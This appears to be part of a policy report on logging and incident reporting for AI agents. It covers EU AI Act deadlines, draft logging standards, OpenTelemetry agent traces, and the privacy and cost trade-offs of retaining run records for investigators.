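The European Union's AI Act has rules on both logs and incident reports. *Article 12*, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's annotated copy of the law, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. It requires the start and end time of each use only for systems that identify people remotely, for example by face. It sets no standard for clock accuracy, such as the two milliseconds required of American grid recorders. *Article 19*, as published by Mishcon de Reya, requires providers to keep the logs they control for at least six months.

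Neither rule applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed both until December 2, 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Systems already on the market by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. An agent that manages a company's storage would probably not count as high-risk.

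The duty to report serious incidents applies from August 2, 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73*, which is 16 months before the earliest logging duty. The law firm Steptoe says the amendments did not change dates that they did not specifically address. Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning of it, within ten if someone has died, and within two if it seriously disrupted critical infrastructure. The 16-month gap may matter less in practice, because the amendments also postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, and it is unclear how much Article 73 can require before those rules apply.

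Two provisions of Article 73 can help in reconstructing the order of failures. A provider may submit an incomplete report first and a full one later, so an early guess about the sequence need not become the official version. The provider must also tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could affect later analysis of the causes. Under the European Union amendments, the AI Office, which supervises some systems directly, can order a company to retain data, but such an order cannot recover logs the company has already deleted.

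The final version of the voluntary code of practice for developers of general-purpose models, published in July 2025, calls for them to report the approximate start and end dates of a serious incident and the chain of events behind it. It also calls for them to keep the information they gather for at least five years. It does not specify the clocks or identifiers that would let an outsider check the chain of events.

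Technical standards could fill these gaps, but the main ones were still drafts in mid-2026. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported in June that the international standard on AI system logging, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and that a related European standard, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by the German electrical engineering association, lists what an earlier draft of the international standard would have companies log. The list includes time stamps, component identifiers and the steps taken after an error, but not clock accuracy. The draft leaves the structure of the log open and calls for long-term storage only where the law requires it. The table of contents in DIN's *Künstliche Intelligenz* (2025), the German edition of that draft, includes a section on detecting faults in the logging component, which would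 help distinguish a broken logger from a system with nothing to log.

The European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, counts an expected change that does not happen as an event. A monitor's failure to send an expected signal would therefore be an event, though it would not be one on a STEP chart. Where harm is irreversible, companies would have to keep logs until someone can identify the harm and attribute it, which could take much longer than six months. But the draft tests traceability by whether an authority can verify that the system ran as approved and within its intended purpose, so a log could pass without showing which of two failures came first.

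OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, provides a common format for recording what software does. Its basic record, the span, covers one operation and includes its start time, its end time and the identifier of the operation that called it, if there was one. That identifier provides the link that happened-before requires. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* applies the format to AI agents, but the project still labels these conventions as in development. Greptime (2026), a database company, describes changes in nearly every recent version, including a new name for the field that identifies the model's provider, so analysts who compare incidents from different months may have to translate between versions. Greptime also says the project dropped separate events for each message because they were too numerous and hard to search, so a trace may preserve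 the order of messages without timing each one.

| Rule or standard | Status | Synchronised time | Links between events | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Articles 12 and 19 | Apply from December 2027 or August 2028 | Not required | General duty of traceability | At least six months |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Applies from August 2026 | Not required | Only between the AI system and the harm | No period set |
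| General-purpose AI code | Final, voluntary | Not required | Chain of events in the report | Five years for incident information |
| ISO/IEC 24970 | Final draft, June 2026 | Time stamps | Component identifiers | As other laws require |
| prEN 18229-1 | Draft, May 2026 | Builds on ISO/IEC 24970 | Traceability of the system's history | For irreversible harm, until someone can attribute it |
| OpenTelemetry for agents | In development | Start and end times, but no synchronisation | Yes | Left to the user |

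A company that combined OpenTelemetry's links with synchronised clocks and the European draft's retention rule would have most of the records needed to test a hypothesis about order. It would still have to add event definitions, tamper-evident storage and a sample of harmless runs. The European Commission published a draft template for Article 73 reports in 2025, and a form of that kind could also help by including a question about how the provider established the order of each pair of events.

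### Privacy, cost and secrecy

Traces can contain private emails, medical questions and passwords, and the longer a company keeps them, the more a thief could steal. Ezell and colleagues recommend putting redacted logs in incident reports and giving complete ones only to investigators, with anonymised identifiers for users. When they wrote in 2025, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years if it detected a violation of its usage policies. Ezell and colleagues recommend a similar default, with longer retention for riskier uses, such as agents that help with financial decisions, can buy things through a user's account or view weapons-related content.

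Keeping logs for thirty days, or even six months, is not long enough for some faults. Anthropic added the workaround that hid its compiler bug about eight months before the bug began to affect Claude's answers. But the evidence for that date was in the code's change history. Such histories contain little personal data, so companies can keep them for years without keeping anyone's conversations.

Investigators can answer many questions about order without the text of a conversation. The sample entry for the storage incident includes no customer data. A company could delete the content of a run after 30 days and keep only its skeleton, meaning the types of event, their times, the links between them and a fingerprint of each deleted text. If a customer later produced a copy of a prompt, the fingerprint would show whether it was genuine. The skeleton would still reveal when somebody used an agent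 and roughly what for. Someone could also identify a short text by fingerprinting many guesses, unless the company included a secret key when computing the fingerprints. A skeleton would not show how the storage agent misread its instruction, so it suits disputes about permissions and backups better than disputes about reasoning.

Skeletons would be cheap to store. If a run has 66 steps, each step produces three entries, and each entry takes 500 bytes, the run takes about 100 kilobytes. A company with a million runs a day would add 36.5 terabytes a year. At an assumed price of $20 per terabyte a month, storing a full year's records would cost about $730 a month. Copies of tool state, such as a whole database before and after each call, would cost far more, so companies could limit those to irreversible actions and the 1% sample.

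Developers also have trade secrets to protect, including their system prompts and the code around the model. To establish order, investigators usually need to know only when a prompt changed, which a version number or fingerprint can show without revealing the text. Replaying a run requires much more information. For serious incidents, Ezell and colleagues suggest secure access on the developer's premises or through a special interface. The public would then have to trust those with access, so Ezell and colleagues also propose publishing part of the data or regular summaries.

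Better records also help plaintiffs, so if logging is voluntary, the companies that keep the best logs take on the most legal risk. A legal minimum for logging would reduce that disadvantage by requiring their competitors to keep logs too.

The hardest case is zero data retention, an arrangement in which a developer agrees not to store an approved customer's data. Ezell and colleagues accept that a full investigation may then be impossible. They suggest strict criteria for which customers qualify, which could reduce deliberate misuse but would do little to prevent accidents like the storage incident, where the customer is an ordinary company with no bad intentions. A better solution is for the customer to keep the trace. Article 19 of the AI Act covers only logs the provider controls, but Article 26 will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for the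 same six-month minimum. The customer would then hold the evidence about its own possible mistakes, so it should send the log's fingerprints to an outside party as the run proceeds.
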